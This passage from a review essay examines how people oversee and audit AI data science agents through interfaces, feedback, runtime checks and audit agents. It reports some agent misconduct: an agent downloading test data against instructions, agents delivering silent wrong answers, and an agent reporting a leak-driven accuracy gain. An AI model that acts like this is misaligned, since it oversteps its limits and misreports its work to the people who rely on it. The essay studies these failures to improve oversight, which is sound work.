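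Participants paid much less attention to warnings that required knowledge of the subject or the data, revising two and asking about one. Chen and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to act when a warning comes with a clear fix, but the neglected warnings may be more important. Running a model on several splits is routine, whereas deciding whether a dormant account counts as a lost customer requires someone who knows the bank. A Revise button cannot supply that knowledge, so the system should send such warnings to someone who has it, much as it might ask an expert to choose between features.

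Chen et al. also propose that agents ask before making high-impact decisions, such as removing records, and explain the reason for each one, what data it affects and how it could change the results. This would turn some warnings into confirmations, ideally for a short list of decisions.

### Confidence and correctness

Chen et al. report the confidence figures in the table as "4.20 vs. 2.60 vs. 5.80" without labelling each number. They state that confidence was highest with MUSE, so 5.80 is the MUSE figure. The other two are probably in the order shown, since Chen et al. normally list raw logs first and MUSE last.

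On that reading, participants with the DiLLS-style interface solved nine of their ten tasks but were the least confident, while those with raw logs solved only half and were more confident. Even if these two confidence figures were swapped, MUSE users would still have been more confident than DiLLS-style users with the same success rate, so confidence is a poor substitute for checking whether the work is right.

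The warnings may explain the pattern. DiLLS-style users saw about eight warnings each and fixed an average of only 0.8, so it's not surprising that they had doubts. Users of raw logs saw no warnings, and one of them, a computer scientist, was "very confident that AI can do everything right". (He solved both of his tasks.)

Participants also rated MUSE far higher for helping them trust the results, and several credited its verification feature, but they used it only five times across ten tasks. Perhaps just having the option reassured them.

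A check can also be accurate and still miss a problem. In the demand forecasting example, the manager asks MUSE to verify an R² score of 0.93, which measures how closely the predictions match actual sales. MUSE recalculates the score and gets the same answer. That rules out a calculation error, but the score could still be high because the model uses information it won't have when it makes real predictions. For example, a model that predicts which customers will leave would be very accurate on past data if that data included the date each customer closed their account. Recalculating its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, and the model would be useless for predicting who will leave next month because those customers don't have a closing date yet.

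A better test of these interfaces would plant an error like this in half of the runs. A good interface should make users less confident in the flawed models and more confident in the sound ones. If it raises confidence in both, it may make the agent's work less safe.

### Steering a longer analysis

MUSE follows an agent that works through one stage after another, but other agents pursue several lines of inquiry at once and decide what to do next based on what they find. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for these agents. It shows the analysis as a timeline, where each plan has a card that turns into a summary when the work is done. Lines through the timeline show which data columns each finding depends on.

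Users can steer the analysis by selecting items on the timeline. They can use Focus to direct later work toward a finding or column, Ignore to direct it away from one, and Elaborate to ask for a deeper explanation of a finding. They can also create, pause, edit or stop individual plans while the rest of the analysis continues.

In one case study, a social media analyst wanted to know what was related to a metric called "hot_degree", whose meaning was unclear. The agent proposed two plans, one for numerical columns and one for categorical and yes/no columns. He paused both, read them, stopped the second and ran the first. He then asked for a formula, and the agent reported one with an R² of 0.95.

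Pausing the plans let him review them before the agent had spent much time or money. But he rejected the second plan before seeing any results from it, so he never learned whether those columns mattered. Steering an agent this way can save effort but leave a gap in the evidence, so a final report should mention the lines of inquiry that someone stopped.

The other case study shows a different risk. A sports analyst exploring data from a single basketball game noticed a finding that blocked shots between Andrew Bogut and LeBron James were more common in the first period than in the third. He used Elaborate to find out why. Two players have few such encounters in one game, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Elaborate encourages the agent to look for mechanisms and root causes, even though there may be nothing to explain. A "Test this" option that checks whether a pattern is likely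 to hold up would be valuable.

Liu and colleagues also ran a study with 12 students, all of whom used AdaLens. Its most prominent results are only ratings:

- The students gave AdaLens an average of 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.
- All 12 thought it would support long analyses better than a chat window, but they were comparing it with their memories of other tools.
- All 12 commented positively on how well they could observe the analysis, and nine on how well they could steer it.

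Nine of the 12 students completed the set tasks using only the written instructions. During free exploration, 11 went back to inspect earlier findings along with the evidence or columns behind them, and nine used Focus or Elaborate on their own initiative. These observations are more useful than the ratings because they show that people will examine evidence when it is easy to reach, but they aren't evidence that the students found errors or that their steering improved their conclusions.

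The sessions were also short for a tool meant for long-running work. The set tasks took 15 minutes and the case studies about an hour each. Two students pointed out that steering well required keeping up with the agent, which would presumably be much harder over a whole day. Liu et al. call for longer studies that compare AdaLens with alternatives.

### Whether the agent uses the feedback

Even careful feedback only helps if the agent acts on it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues noticed that their AI sometimes wrote code that appeared to ignore an edited assumption. In the basketball case, by contrast, two columns disappeared from later rounds after the analyst told AdaLens to ignore them.

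In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use exploratory findings at all. They studied AIDE and ML-Master, two open-source agents that write many versions of a modelling program, score them and build on the promising ones. Both ran on GPT-5-mini and worked on nine tabular prediction tasks.

The researchers inserted the results of a deliberately misleading exploratory analysis into the agents' context, the text the model reads before each step. For AIDE, they made these results look like a record of the agent's own earlier work. Agents that relied on such findings should have chosen worse features and scored lower.

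The scores showed no consistent or significant change. According to a language model's review of the logs, AIDE acknowledged the false analysis in only 21 percent of cases, and the analysis affected its choice of features in 5 percent.

It is good that the agents ignored bad information, but they might ignore good information too. Au and colleagues conclude that current agents do not meaningfully act on exploratory analysis. Their experiment only partly supports this conclusion because it included no runs with a correct and useful analysis. Such runs are needed to distinguish an agent that rejects false findings from one that overlooks all findings.

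The inserted text may also have given the agents little to act on. The example in Au et al. describes an unbalanced target and several correlated columns, and a competent modeller might reasonably change nothing in response. It also mentions columns such as "p_days" and "p_outcome", which would make no sense in the wine quality task. If every task received the same text, the agents were often right to ignore it.

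There are two more reasons not to apply the 5 percent figure directly to human feedback. The agents' standard instructions told them to avoid exploratory analysis, which discouraged them from using the analysis the researchers inserted. The inserted text also did not come from a user. Developers generally train language models to follow users' instructions, so an agent would probably give more weight to a direct request to drop a column than to an old note about correlations.

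Still, the result is a useful warning for anyone adding a checkpoint at the exploration stage, as Rahman and colleagues recommend. A reviewer might read the churn agent's exploration, correctly object to one of its findings and approve the next stage. If the agent then builds the model it would have built anyway, the checkpoint has achieved nothing, but the bank may trust the model more because the record shows that an expert reviewed the work.

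Where possible, enforcing feedback in the data or the software is safer than relying on the agent to follow an instruction. For example, if the reviewer sees that the bank fills in a "reason for closing" column only after a customer has left, they could tell the agent not to use it, but deleting the column from the agent's copy of the data ensures that it can't.

Some feedback is harder to enforce. If the reviewer changes the definition of churn, the agent has to rewrite part of its code, and someone should confirm that it has. The interface could show which lines changed after the comment, and the next checkpoint could begin with the reviewer's earlier requests and the evidence that the agent carried them out. Checking this would take a few minutes and would also catch requests the agent misunderstood.

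Including important directions in the original task may also help, as Sahu and colleagues' results with specific goals suggest. But reviewers can't anticipate everything, and exploration is valuable partly because it finds things nobody thought to mention.

In a fairly simple direct experiment, researchers could run the same agent many times on a data set with a known trap, such as the "reason for closing" column. In some runs a user would point out the trap after exploration, in others the same text would appear as a note in the agent's memory, and in the rest the agent would receive no warning. Comparing the final models would show how often feedback at this stage changes the model and whether the feedback's apparent source matters.

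## Asking experts to choose between features

An agent can invent far more features than anyone has time to test, and knowing which ones are worth testing often takes knowledge of the business, so feature engineering is a good stage at which to consult an expert. But an expert asked to judge all 200-odd features in the churn project would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Li, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning*, propose a system that asks about two features at a time, and only when the answer could matter. The system feeds the answer into a calculation, so the feedback can't go unused the way most of the inserted findings did in Au and colleagues' experiment.

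### When the system asks

Most systems that use a language model for feature engineering let it both propose features and choose which to test. Li and colleagues argue that language models choose badly because they can't reliably estimate how useful a feature will be, so they waste tests on unpromising ideas. In their system, the language model only proposes. Each round goes as follows:

1. The language model reads the column descriptions, the goal and the results of earlier tests, then proposes 15 features as short pieces of code. These join a pool of untested features from earlier rounds.
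2. A much smaller model, called a surrogate, estimates how useful each feature in the pool would be and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. The system picks the most promising feature, A, and the runner-up, B.
4. If two conditions hold, a person says which of the two looks better, and the surrogate adjusts its estimates.
5. The system adds the chosen feature to the data, retrains the predictive model and scores it on validation data, which it held back from training. It keeps the feature only if the score improves.

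The surrogate saves time because step 5 is slow. In a timing test with 10,000 columns, the surrogate and the selection took about 0.6 seconds per round, while retraining and scoring took 23 seconds.

The surrogate is a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. Each setting gives its own estimate for a feature. The average of these estimates is μ, and their standard deviation, σ, is the uncertainty. For a feature *e* in round *t*, the system calculates an upper confidence bound:

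UCBₜ(e) = μₜ(e) + √βₜ × σₜ(e)

The upper confidence bound is an optimistic guess at a feature's usefulness. A is the feature with the highest upper bound, and B is the one with the second highest. Because the system ranks features by this bound, it sometimes tests one with a mediocre estimate that might turn out to be very good. Subtracting the same amount from μ, instead of adding it, gives the lower confidence bound (LCB), a pessimistic guess.

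The multiplier β sets how wide the range between the two bounds is:

βₜ = 2 ln(|Sₜ| π² t² / 3δ)

Here |Sₜ| is the number of features in the pool, and δ is the accepted chance that any feature's true usefulness ever falls outside its range. Li and colleagues set δ to 0.1. With 15 candidates in round 1, β is about 12.4, so each range extends √β, or about 3.52, standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

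The system asks the person only if both of these conditions hold:

- **Overlap:** UCB(B) > LCB(A). B's range reaches above the bottom of A's, so B could be the better feature.
- **Cost:** √β × (σ(A) + σ(B)) ≥ γ. The two uncertainties are large enough to justify the cost of asking, γ.

In round 1, with γ set to 4 as in the paper, the two uncertainties must add up to at least 4 / 3.52, or about 1.14. Suppose, in the churn project, A is a customer's balance divided by their tenure, and B is the number of months since they last used their card. The table shows how the system would treat three invented sets of estimates, with each uncertainty in brackets.

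| Situation | A | B | Overlap | √β × (σ(A) + σ(B)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar estimates, both uncertain | 1.0 (0.7) | 0.8 (0.6) | Yes: B could be as high as 2.9 and A as low as −1.5 | 4.6 | Asks |
| Similar estimates, both fairly certain | 1.0 (0.3) | 0.9 (0.2) | Yes: B could be as high as 1.6 and A as low as −0.1 | 1.8 | Does not ask |
| A far ahead | 6.0 (0.7) | 0.5 (0.6) | No: B is at most 2.6 and A at least 3.5 | 4.6 | Does not ask |

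The cost condition ignores the gap between the two estimates. If A's estimate in the last row were 5.0, its range would start at 2.5, just below B's upper limit of 2.6. Both conditions would then hold, and the system would interrupt the expert for a possible gain of less than 0.1, even though asking costs 4. It would be simpler to ask only when UCB(B) − LCB(A) is at least γ. Li and colleagues prove that this difference is the most the expert's answer could gain, as long as the ranges are right, so this test could replace both conditions.

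They chose the value 4 by experiment, to balance performance against the number of questions, and did not relate it to an expert's time. A bank would need to find its own value, especially if it scored its models differently.

The ranges may also be less reliable than δ suggests. The proof that they hold with 90 percent probability assumes that the surrogate's uncertainty is accurate. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate's estimates can be poor in early rounds, when it has few results to learn from. They expect an expert to help most in those same rounds.

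### What an answer changes

The system treats the expert's answer as evidence about which feature is better and does not follow it as an order. It assumes that the probability of the expert choosing A is:

P(A preferred) = Φ(η × [ĝ(A) − ĝ(B)])

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. ĝ is the usefulness predicted by one plausible setting of the surrogate, and η, set to 1, is how much to trust the expert. If a setting predicts that A is one point more useful than B, it therefore gives an 84 percent probability that the expert will choose A. If the expert chooses B, that setting loses influence and settings that predicted B to be more useful gain influence. The system then recalculates both upper bounds and tests the feature with the higher one.

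In the first row of the table, A starts ahead, with an upper bound of 3.47 against B's 2.91. Suppose the expert knows that customers usually stop using their card before they leave, and picks B. If we assume the two estimates are independent, which is a simplification of the paper's method, A's bound falls to 2.91 and B's rises to 3.01, so the system tests B. If A's estimate had started at 2.0, A would have stayed ahead, and the system would have tested A despite the expert's advice.

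That is reasonable when the aim is accuracy, since experts make mistakes and a test on the data will settle the question. However, the expert can't veto a feature. The feature that isn't tested stays in the pool and can come up again, and only the validation score determines whether the system keeps it. The expert also has to choose one of the two, even if both are unacceptable.

### Tests with a simulated expert

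Li and colleagues tested the system on 18 data sets, 13 of which involved sorting cases into categories. GPT-4o proposed the features over 50 rounds. One data set was a company's private data, so the model could not have seen it in training. They compared the results with those of four other automated methods, two of which also used a language model, and measured what share of the best competing method's error the system eliminated.

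| Predictive model | Average error reduction without feedback | Average error reduction with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, a simple neural network | 7.24% | 8.96% |
| XGBoost, which combines decision trees | 9.02% | 11.23% |

The "human" who gave this feedback was also GPT-4o. The researchers showed it SHAP scores, which estimate how much each column contributes to a model's predictions, and asked it to choose the more promising feature. The benchmark therefore tests whether the system can use advice from a source with extra information about the data, but not what a banker's knowledge would add.

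The 11.23 percent figure is probably a misprint for 12.23 percent. The scores for the individual data sets average to 12.23, and the 3.21-point gain from feedback reported in the text also fits that number.

The improvement is smaller than these percentages suggest. The underlying measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a customer who left, above a randomly chosen negative one. Simulated feedback raised average AUROC across the 13 data sets by about 0.2 percentage points with MLP and 0.3 with XGBoost. The airline passenger data set accounts for much of the total error reduction. When it is excluded, the average reduction with MLP falls to about 4.5 percent without feedback and 5.7 percent with feedback.

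The data set closest to the churn project covers 7,043 telecoms customers. On that data set, feedback left AUROC unchanged with MLP and raised it from 85.8 to 86.3 with XGBoost. Feedback lowered the score in three of the 26 comparisons, including XGBoost on the heart disease data.

When a stronger language model, GPT-5, proposed the features, feedback from the older GPT-4o still raised average AUROC from 85.9 to 86.5 with MLP and from 88.0 to 88.7 with XGBoost. This may be because the SHAP scores gave GPT-4o information that GPT-5 lacked. If so, a developer could try giving those scores directly to the surrogate and ask the expert only questions that the data can't answer.

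The researchers split each data set into training and validation data and don't mention a separate set for a final test. A system that tries 50 features and keeps those that raise the validation score will keep some that improved the score only by chance. The comparison between versions with and without feedback is still fairly fair, but the scores are probably too high.

### Results with real participants

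Li and colleagues then recruited 31 people with a background in machine learning, such as engineers and graduate students, to build features that would help predict airline passengers' satisfaction. Everyone first saw SHAP scores for the original columns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of working, all with 40 rounds:

- In the control condition, the person told the language model what feature to create in every round.
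- In the self-reasoning condition, the system selected features as described above, but the language model decided when to ask the person for a preference.
- In the third condition, the overlap and cost conditions decided when to ask.

People who worked with the overlap and cost conditions ended with significantly better models than the control group (p = 0.011 in the paper, but 0.001 on Li and colleagues' conference slides). They also finished faster and reported a lower mental workload (both p < 0.001).

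The comparison with the control group provides little evidence about the effect of human feedback, because the two groups differed in much more than the timing of the system's questions. Control participants had to think of the features themselves, without a surrogate to help them choose. The study also had no group in which the system worked alone. In the earlier benchmark, the system scored 96.9 on the airline data without feedback and 97.3 with the simulated expert, so most of the advantage may have come from the automated search.

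The self-reasoning group gives a much cleaner test of the rule for asking. Participants whose questions came from the rule finished faster (p = 0.02) and reported a lower workload (p = 0.043) than those whose questions came at the language model's discretion. Li and colleagues report no significant difference in model performance between the groups. The rule seems to have saved effort without obviously harming the result, although with about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest drop in performance.

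Selective questioning is promising for other checkpoints too, and perhaps for limiting how often people have to approve actions. But it works here because a wrong choice wastes only one test, and every test produces a score the surrogate can learn from. An agent that deletes the wrong table can't correct the mistake by trying again.

### Autonomous agents against guided teams

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the expert could only choose between features that the system had already proposed. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that gave people much more freedom. Over ten days in October 2025, 29 teams with 80 members in total could use any AI tools they liked. The 17 challenges came from six industries and included predicting loan defaults and hospital readmissions.

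The AgentDS organisers generated the data themselves. They moved some of the information that determined the answer out of the main table and into images, documents or other files, then checked that a standard model trained on the table alone performed poorly. AgentDS therefore tests tasks on which domain knowledge helps, but it can't show how common such tasks are.

Each challenge used its own accuracy measure, so the organisers converted ranks into a common score:

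q = (n − r) / (n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of entrants who submitted a solution and *r* is the entrant's rank, so first place scores 1. The overall score averages these scores within each industry and then across the six industries. Luo and colleagues scored several AI systems on the same scale. Three were agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 that could run code and revise their work. Other models had to write a complete solution in a single reply.

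| Entrant | How it worked | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | People with AI tools | 0.860 |
| MorphMind | Autonomous agent | 0.510 |
| Claude Code | Autonomous agent | 0.458 |
| GPT-5.5 | Single reply | 0.415 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single reply | 0.391 |
| Julius AI | Autonomous agent | 0.382 |
| GPT-4o | Single reply | 0.183 |

The best team scored far above every AI system, but Claude Code's 0.458 would have placed 10th of 29, well above the median team's 0.156. Part of the reason is that teams scored zero on any challenge they skipped, while the agents attempted all of them, so the ranking reflects persistence as well as skill.

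Each agent had ten minutes per challenge, whereas the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge. In the University of Minnesota's *MS Student James Sargsyan Earns Top Rankings in AgentDS Benchmark Competition*, Sargsyan recalls going to bed in first place in healthcare and waking up in tenth, which suggests how much work the teams put in. An agent with more time might have closed some of the gap.

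A separate test suggests that it would. Clark's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* reports on agents that had 24 hours for each of three past DrivenData contests, with no expert guidance. On a task scoring recordings of children's literacy exercises, the best model built by GPT-5.2 Codex would have ranked 12th of 37. When Clark's team let the agent run for nine days, it reached seventh.

Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. They had no teams working without AI, so their results support only the claim that people with AI outperform AI alone. Even that comparison is between the best of 29 teams and individual agents, and the researchers call for controlled studies.

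The report has little evidence on stronger models. An earlier version listed the same score, 0.458, for Claude Code running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure for Opus 4.7 may not come from a new run. The single-reply results show progress more clearly, rising from 0.183 for GPT-4o to 0.415 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.933 on predicting the shelf life of food, close to the best entrants. Stronger models have appeared since, and the gap may now be smaller.

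Autonomous agents already did well on well-specified tasks with older models. *EurekAgent* (2026) lists results for seven past Kaggle competitions, in which Famou-Agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, always beat the median competitor and earned a medal 71 percent of the time. Expert guidance probably helps most when important information is missing from the main table or the task description.

### What participants say they added

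Several teams in AgentDS reported that they had started with autonomous agents and then abandoned them. One found that its agents were expensive and needed a lot of prompt writing. It got better results once people directed the work and AI wrote the code.

The clearest human contribution was domain knowledge. In the healthcare challenges, participants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and built features to show whether a patient was stable or recovering. Others added business rules, such as thresholds for credit risk. A system like Li and colleagues' could test such features, but only if the language model proposed them. Letting the expert add a feature to the pool would be an easy improvement.

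Participants also rejected the AI's ideas. Some found that models from several companies kept suggesting complicated feature sets that lowered their validation scores, so they started working out their own approach first and using the agent only to carry it out.

Some participants passed over the model with the best validation score and chose a slightly weaker one. The gap between their validation and test scores suggested that the stronger model was overfitting, meaning that it had learned quirks of the data it was built on. They could see this partly because the competition scored their submissions on hidden test data. A bank about to release a churn model gets no such scores, although it could hold back data on some recent customers for a single final test.

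Agents often made this choice badly in Clark's tests. On the literacy task, Claude Opus 4.5 submitted a final model that ranked 33rd of 37, although an earlier version would have ranked 19th. On an image task, it planned to check its models on five different splits of the data but used only one. A reviewer could have noticed the skipped checks even if they didn't know which model would rank best.

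These reports are useful descriptions of what skilled people do, but weaker evidence of why those people won. The participants were explaining their own success, and nobody removed the human decisions to see what would change. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of collaboration is observational.

### Better accuracy and safer decisions

Both studies measured predictive performance, and the user study also measured time, workload, satisfaction and trust. Neither measured whether human involvement made decisions safer, and a feature can improve all of the measured outcomes even if a bank should never use it.

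The most obvious example is leakage, in which a model learns from information it should not have. A feature for predicting churn at a bank might count calls from the retention team, which phones customers after they ask to close an account. The same calls appear in the validation data, so the feature would greatly improve the validation score and Li and colleagues' system would keep it. An expert who recognised the problem could prefer the other feature, but the call count would stay in the pool and could be chosen in a later round.

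The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the language model not to propose features that need the answer and telling the simulated expert to avoid leakage. But they did not plant any leaky features or count how many got through.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent chose between model configurations. One, trained with 80 extra examples that the agent had added, reached 75.00 percent validation accuracy, against 71.67 percent for the baseline. The agent chose it and reported an improvement of 3.33 percentage points. When the agent worked with the paper's oversight method, it traced the source of the extra examples and found that eight were slightly altered copies of validation records. It then delivered the baseline and told the user about the leak. A benchmark that counts only accuracy would have marked this safer decision as a failure because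 the baseline scored lower.

The problem may be common. According to SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), an AI-written summary of an October 2026 paper, most agent solutions to 220 data science tasks contained at least one methodological failure, and leakage was associated with higher accuracy.

Involving a person doesn't always prevent leakage either. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* identifies leakage as a widespread reason that published results can't be reproduced. According to *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan found hundreds of affected studies, which human researchers had conducted. Leakage is a silent error whose only sign is often a result that looks too good.

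Researchers could measure it, though. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test in which experimenters flip 20 or 30 percent of the labels in the validation and test data. If 20 percent of a set of yes/no labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model should agree with only about 80 percent of them. An agent that reports a much higher score has probably used the test labels. The test would probably not catch the retention calls, which are misleading because of when the bank records them. Catching that feature requires someone who knows how the bank works, so an experiment on expert feedback should include some features of this kind.

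The other danger is that a feature may be a proxy for a protected trait, as when a postcode largely reveals a customer's ethnicity. Two of Li and colleagues' data sets, on loan approval and income, include demographic information. The simulated expert's instructions favoured features built on columns with high SHAP scores and did not mention protected traits. If age were among the strongest predictors of who gets a loan, those instructions would push the system towards features based on age. AgentDS included credit and insurance challenges but ranked entrants only on predictive performance.

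Asking an expert which of two features is "more promising" is the wrong way to guard against either danger. The expert should also be able to mark a feature as unacceptable and give a reason, and the software should then remove it from the pool permanently. Even an attentive expert will need help from the data to spot proxies. A postcode looks harmless in a line of code, so the bank may have to compare the model's predictions across ethnic groups to find out that it is acting as a proxy for ethnicity.

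## Checking conclusions and keeping an audit trail

Interpretation, when the agent turns results into conclusions, is probably the hardest stage to review. A feature that leaks the target is a mistake whatever question the bank wants answered, but a reviewer can judge a conclusion only against that question, and also has to trust every step that led to it.

Suppose a manager asks how many customers the bank lost last quarter. The agent could count closed accounts or customers with no account left open, and it could include people who stopped using their cards. Each version runs without errors and gives a believable number. Zhou and colleagues note that data tasks rarely have one correct analysis, and that when something does crash, the error message often describes a later symptom and gives little clue about the original mistake.

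### How a clean run produces a wrong number

Joining two tables can easily produce a silent error, a wrong answer with no crash or warning. Say the churn agent is calculating how much revenue comes from customers who contact support. The customer table has one row per customer, and the support table has one row per call. The agent joins them by customer ID, the correct column, and adds up the revenue.

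| Customer | Annual revenue | Support calls | Revenue counted after the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £100 | 3 | £300 |
| Ben | £200 | 1 | £200 |
| Cara | £300 | 2 | £600 |
| Total | £600 | 6 | £1,100 |

The join repeats each customer's revenue once per call, so the total nearly doubles. The average falls from £200 to £183 because Ana brings in the least and calls the most. The bank would overestimate callers' total value and underestimate the value of a typical caller. Someone has to notice the problem before they can fix both figures by counting each customer once.

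The agent may also build on the mistake, for example by using the inflated revenue to decide who gets a retention offer. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) raises the same concern about drug research, where an agent made a small error and kept going.

Silent errors are common even in agents that check themselves. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined DS-STAR, a data science agent that repeatedly verifies its work. The agent scored zero on 580 of 1,054 benchmark tasks. In 405 of those 580, or 38 percent of all tasks, it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a failure.

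### Automated checks during the analysis

Yan and colleagues built RADAR to catch some of these errors while the agent works. RADAR is a runtime, the software that carries out the agent's operations. It keeps two kinds of information.

For each source, RADAR records the file, the position within the file (such as a sheet name), the columns, some typical values, and whether it inspected all of the source or only part. The agent can perform only eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a database query. Each query request names its input tables and its output, and RADAR stores the request with the result, including the number of rows.

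RADAR then compares new requests with these records:

| What RADAR finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A query filters for a value that the column does not contain | Rejects the query and lists the real values |
| A query uses a column name that none of its inputs has | Rejects the query |
| A query combines two tables of several rows without a rule for matching them | Asks for a rule, or for an explicit request for every combination |
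| A filter or join returns nothing | Returns the empty result with a diagnosis, and the agent decides |
| The final answer has the wrong type or lacks a required file | Refuses the answer |

The first check shows why it matters how much RADAR has inspected. If the agent filters for "United States" and the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", the query should fail. But if RADAR has seen only the first few rows, "United States" could appear further down. It therefore rejects the query only when its list of values, *L*, is complete:

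0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here *d* is the number of different values in the column, and τ is the maximum length of a list RADAR will compile. The second part means that *L* has no repeats and contains as many values as the column does.

RADAR's check on joins stopped a mistake that an ordinary agent made. The task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The ordinary agent merged them without a matching rule, which paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and gave 25 rows. RADAR rejected the same kind of merge, and its agent then matched the entries by rank.

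However, the support-call join would pass every check in the table because it has a valid matching rule and returns rows. RADAR would record that three customers became six rows, so a careful reader could find the problem, but nothing would stop the agent. It would help to add a rule that compares the number of rows with the number of different customers before the agent adds up revenue. The checks on joins and filters also work only on database queries, so they would presumably miss the same mistake written in Python.

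Yan and colleagues tested RADAR on three benchmarks. KramaBench consists of questions about large, mixed collections of files, DA-Code covers data preparation, modelling and exploration, and DABStep uses financial data. All the agents ran on the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last two columns show results for RADAR with one part removed.

| | RADAR | Best competing agent | Without source exploration | Without runtime checks |
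|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench score (104 tasks) | 72.3 | 53.2 | 61.6 | 64.6 |
| DA-Code score (500 tasks) | 52.9 | 46.4 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| DABStep score (450 tasks) | 52.4 | 32.9 | 44.2 | 42.2 |
| Silent errors (all 1,054 tasks) | 289 | 405 (DS-STAR) | 409 | 377 |

These are large gains. On KramaBench, RADAR came close to the 76.8 scored by human experts. It still led 74.7 to 58.0 when the researchers gave every agent the right files, so better file-finding explains only part of its advantage. However, RADAR did slightly worse than DS-STAR on DABStep's easy tasks.

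RADAR's source exploration and runtime checks both seem to matter. Without source exploration, RADAR made about as many silent errors as DS-STAR, even with the runtime checks. The version without runtime checks also lost the diagnostic feedback and automatic repairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. The count of silent errors is probably too low for every system, because Yan and colleagues looked for them only in runs that scored zero. A partly wrong answer could earn some credit and so not be counted.

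RADAR's checks are automated, no person took part in the tests, and the tests did not measure whether its records help a human auditor. The remaining errors suggest that a person should check the scope of the analysis and the choice of data. Among delivered answers, errors of scope or data selection fell only slightly, from 17.6 percent with DS-STAR to 15.6 percent with RADAR, while mistakes in transforming data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent.

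RADAR relies on the language model to interpret the question. A reviewer of the churn analysis should therefore spend less time checking column names and more time checking whether the agent chose the right customers, the right period and the bank's own definition of a lost customer. The reviewer also has to decide whether the conclusion follows from the numbers, which RADAR does not check.

### Questioning a saved analysis

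*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) gives people a larger role. Its system analyses scientific data in rounds, each testing one hypothesis through a series of queries to specialised agents. Between rounds, a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis.

DiscoveryAgent stores its history in two places:

- A tree of files, organised by round and query, holds the state of the agents. It includes their conversations, the results so far and the settings, with a readable version of each query and its result. Where a scientist chose the hypothesis, it can also include the alternatives.
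- Git, a tool programmers use to track versions of files, holds the code, data and figures. A label links each saved version to its round and query.

Together they show what the agents were working from and what was on disk at each step. Queen and colleagues call the saved states "checkpoints" too, although nobody has to review them before the work continues.

A long project can produce tens of thousands of lines of code, far too many to read before every decision. Scientists instead ask an *audit agent*, a separate AI system that searches the saved history and points to the evidence. The standard version cannot edit files or rerun the research. However, it can use shell commands, which can normally change files, so the file permissions also need to be read-only. Another version can run new code but writes its output to a separate folder.

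An auditor that only reads can confirm that a reported number matches the saved result, but finding out whether that result is right may require a new calculation, so the ability to run code is important. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes an experiment in which agents linked 1.92 million reported numbers, too many for anyone to check by hand, to output files. Maier concludes that agents are reliable checkers when they run the code.

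In a genetics project, an audit showed that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, treating all those beginning with "CD" as related. The code ran, but the families made no biological sense, which undermined that round's conclusion. In a home insurance project, an economist repeatedly had to correct the agent between rounds because it kept trying to draw causal conclusions from data that could only support descriptive ones.

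An audit also found that an agent predicting the effects of protein mutations had downloaded the test data, despite instructions not to. The audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The saved history let the researchers restore the state from the end of round 5, block known sources of the answers and continue from round 6 instead of starting again.

### Tests with planted errors

Queen and colleagues tested how well auditors could catch false claims. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on classifying stars and falsified 25 of them, for instance by inflating a result, removing a caveat or changing a sample size. They made five such sets and, for comparison, did the same for Kosmos, another AI scientist, and for a general coding agent. Auditors running on the same models then used the history each system had left to label each claim as supported, misrepresented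 or uncertain.

The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision, *P*, the share of flagged claims that were really false, and recall, *R*, the share of false claims that the auditor flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The strongest auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, achieved an F1 of 0.965 using DiscoveryAgent's history. An auditor that missed one of the 25 false claims and wrongly flagged one true claim would score 0.96, while one that flagged every claim would score 0.67. Scores were lower for the histories of Kosmos and the coding agent, and dropped further with weaker auditors.

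When the auditors saw only the reports, F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Answers of "uncertain" did not count as detections, so the auditors' caution may explain some of the drop. Still, a well-written report on its own gives an auditor little evidence for checking its conclusions.

The misses are informative because the evidence was usually there:

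- Kosmos's report inflated the share of stars with a certain measurement from 44.3 to 58.7 percent. Three of six auditors caught it. The summary they needed only pointed to another file with the true figure.
- The coding agent's report left out a warning that the same data had served both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

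This test measures whether a report matches its history. If the agent had calculated £1,100 of revenue from the faulty join and reported £1,100, an auditor that only compared the two would label the claim supported. Queen and colleagues also distinguish finding errors in a report from establishing that the science is correct.

They also ran a small study with eight machine learning researchers, who had an hour to review a paper containing 36 planted errors. Four received the paper and the code and could not use AI tools. The other four also had the saved history and an audit agent.

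| Average per person | Paper and code | With history and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

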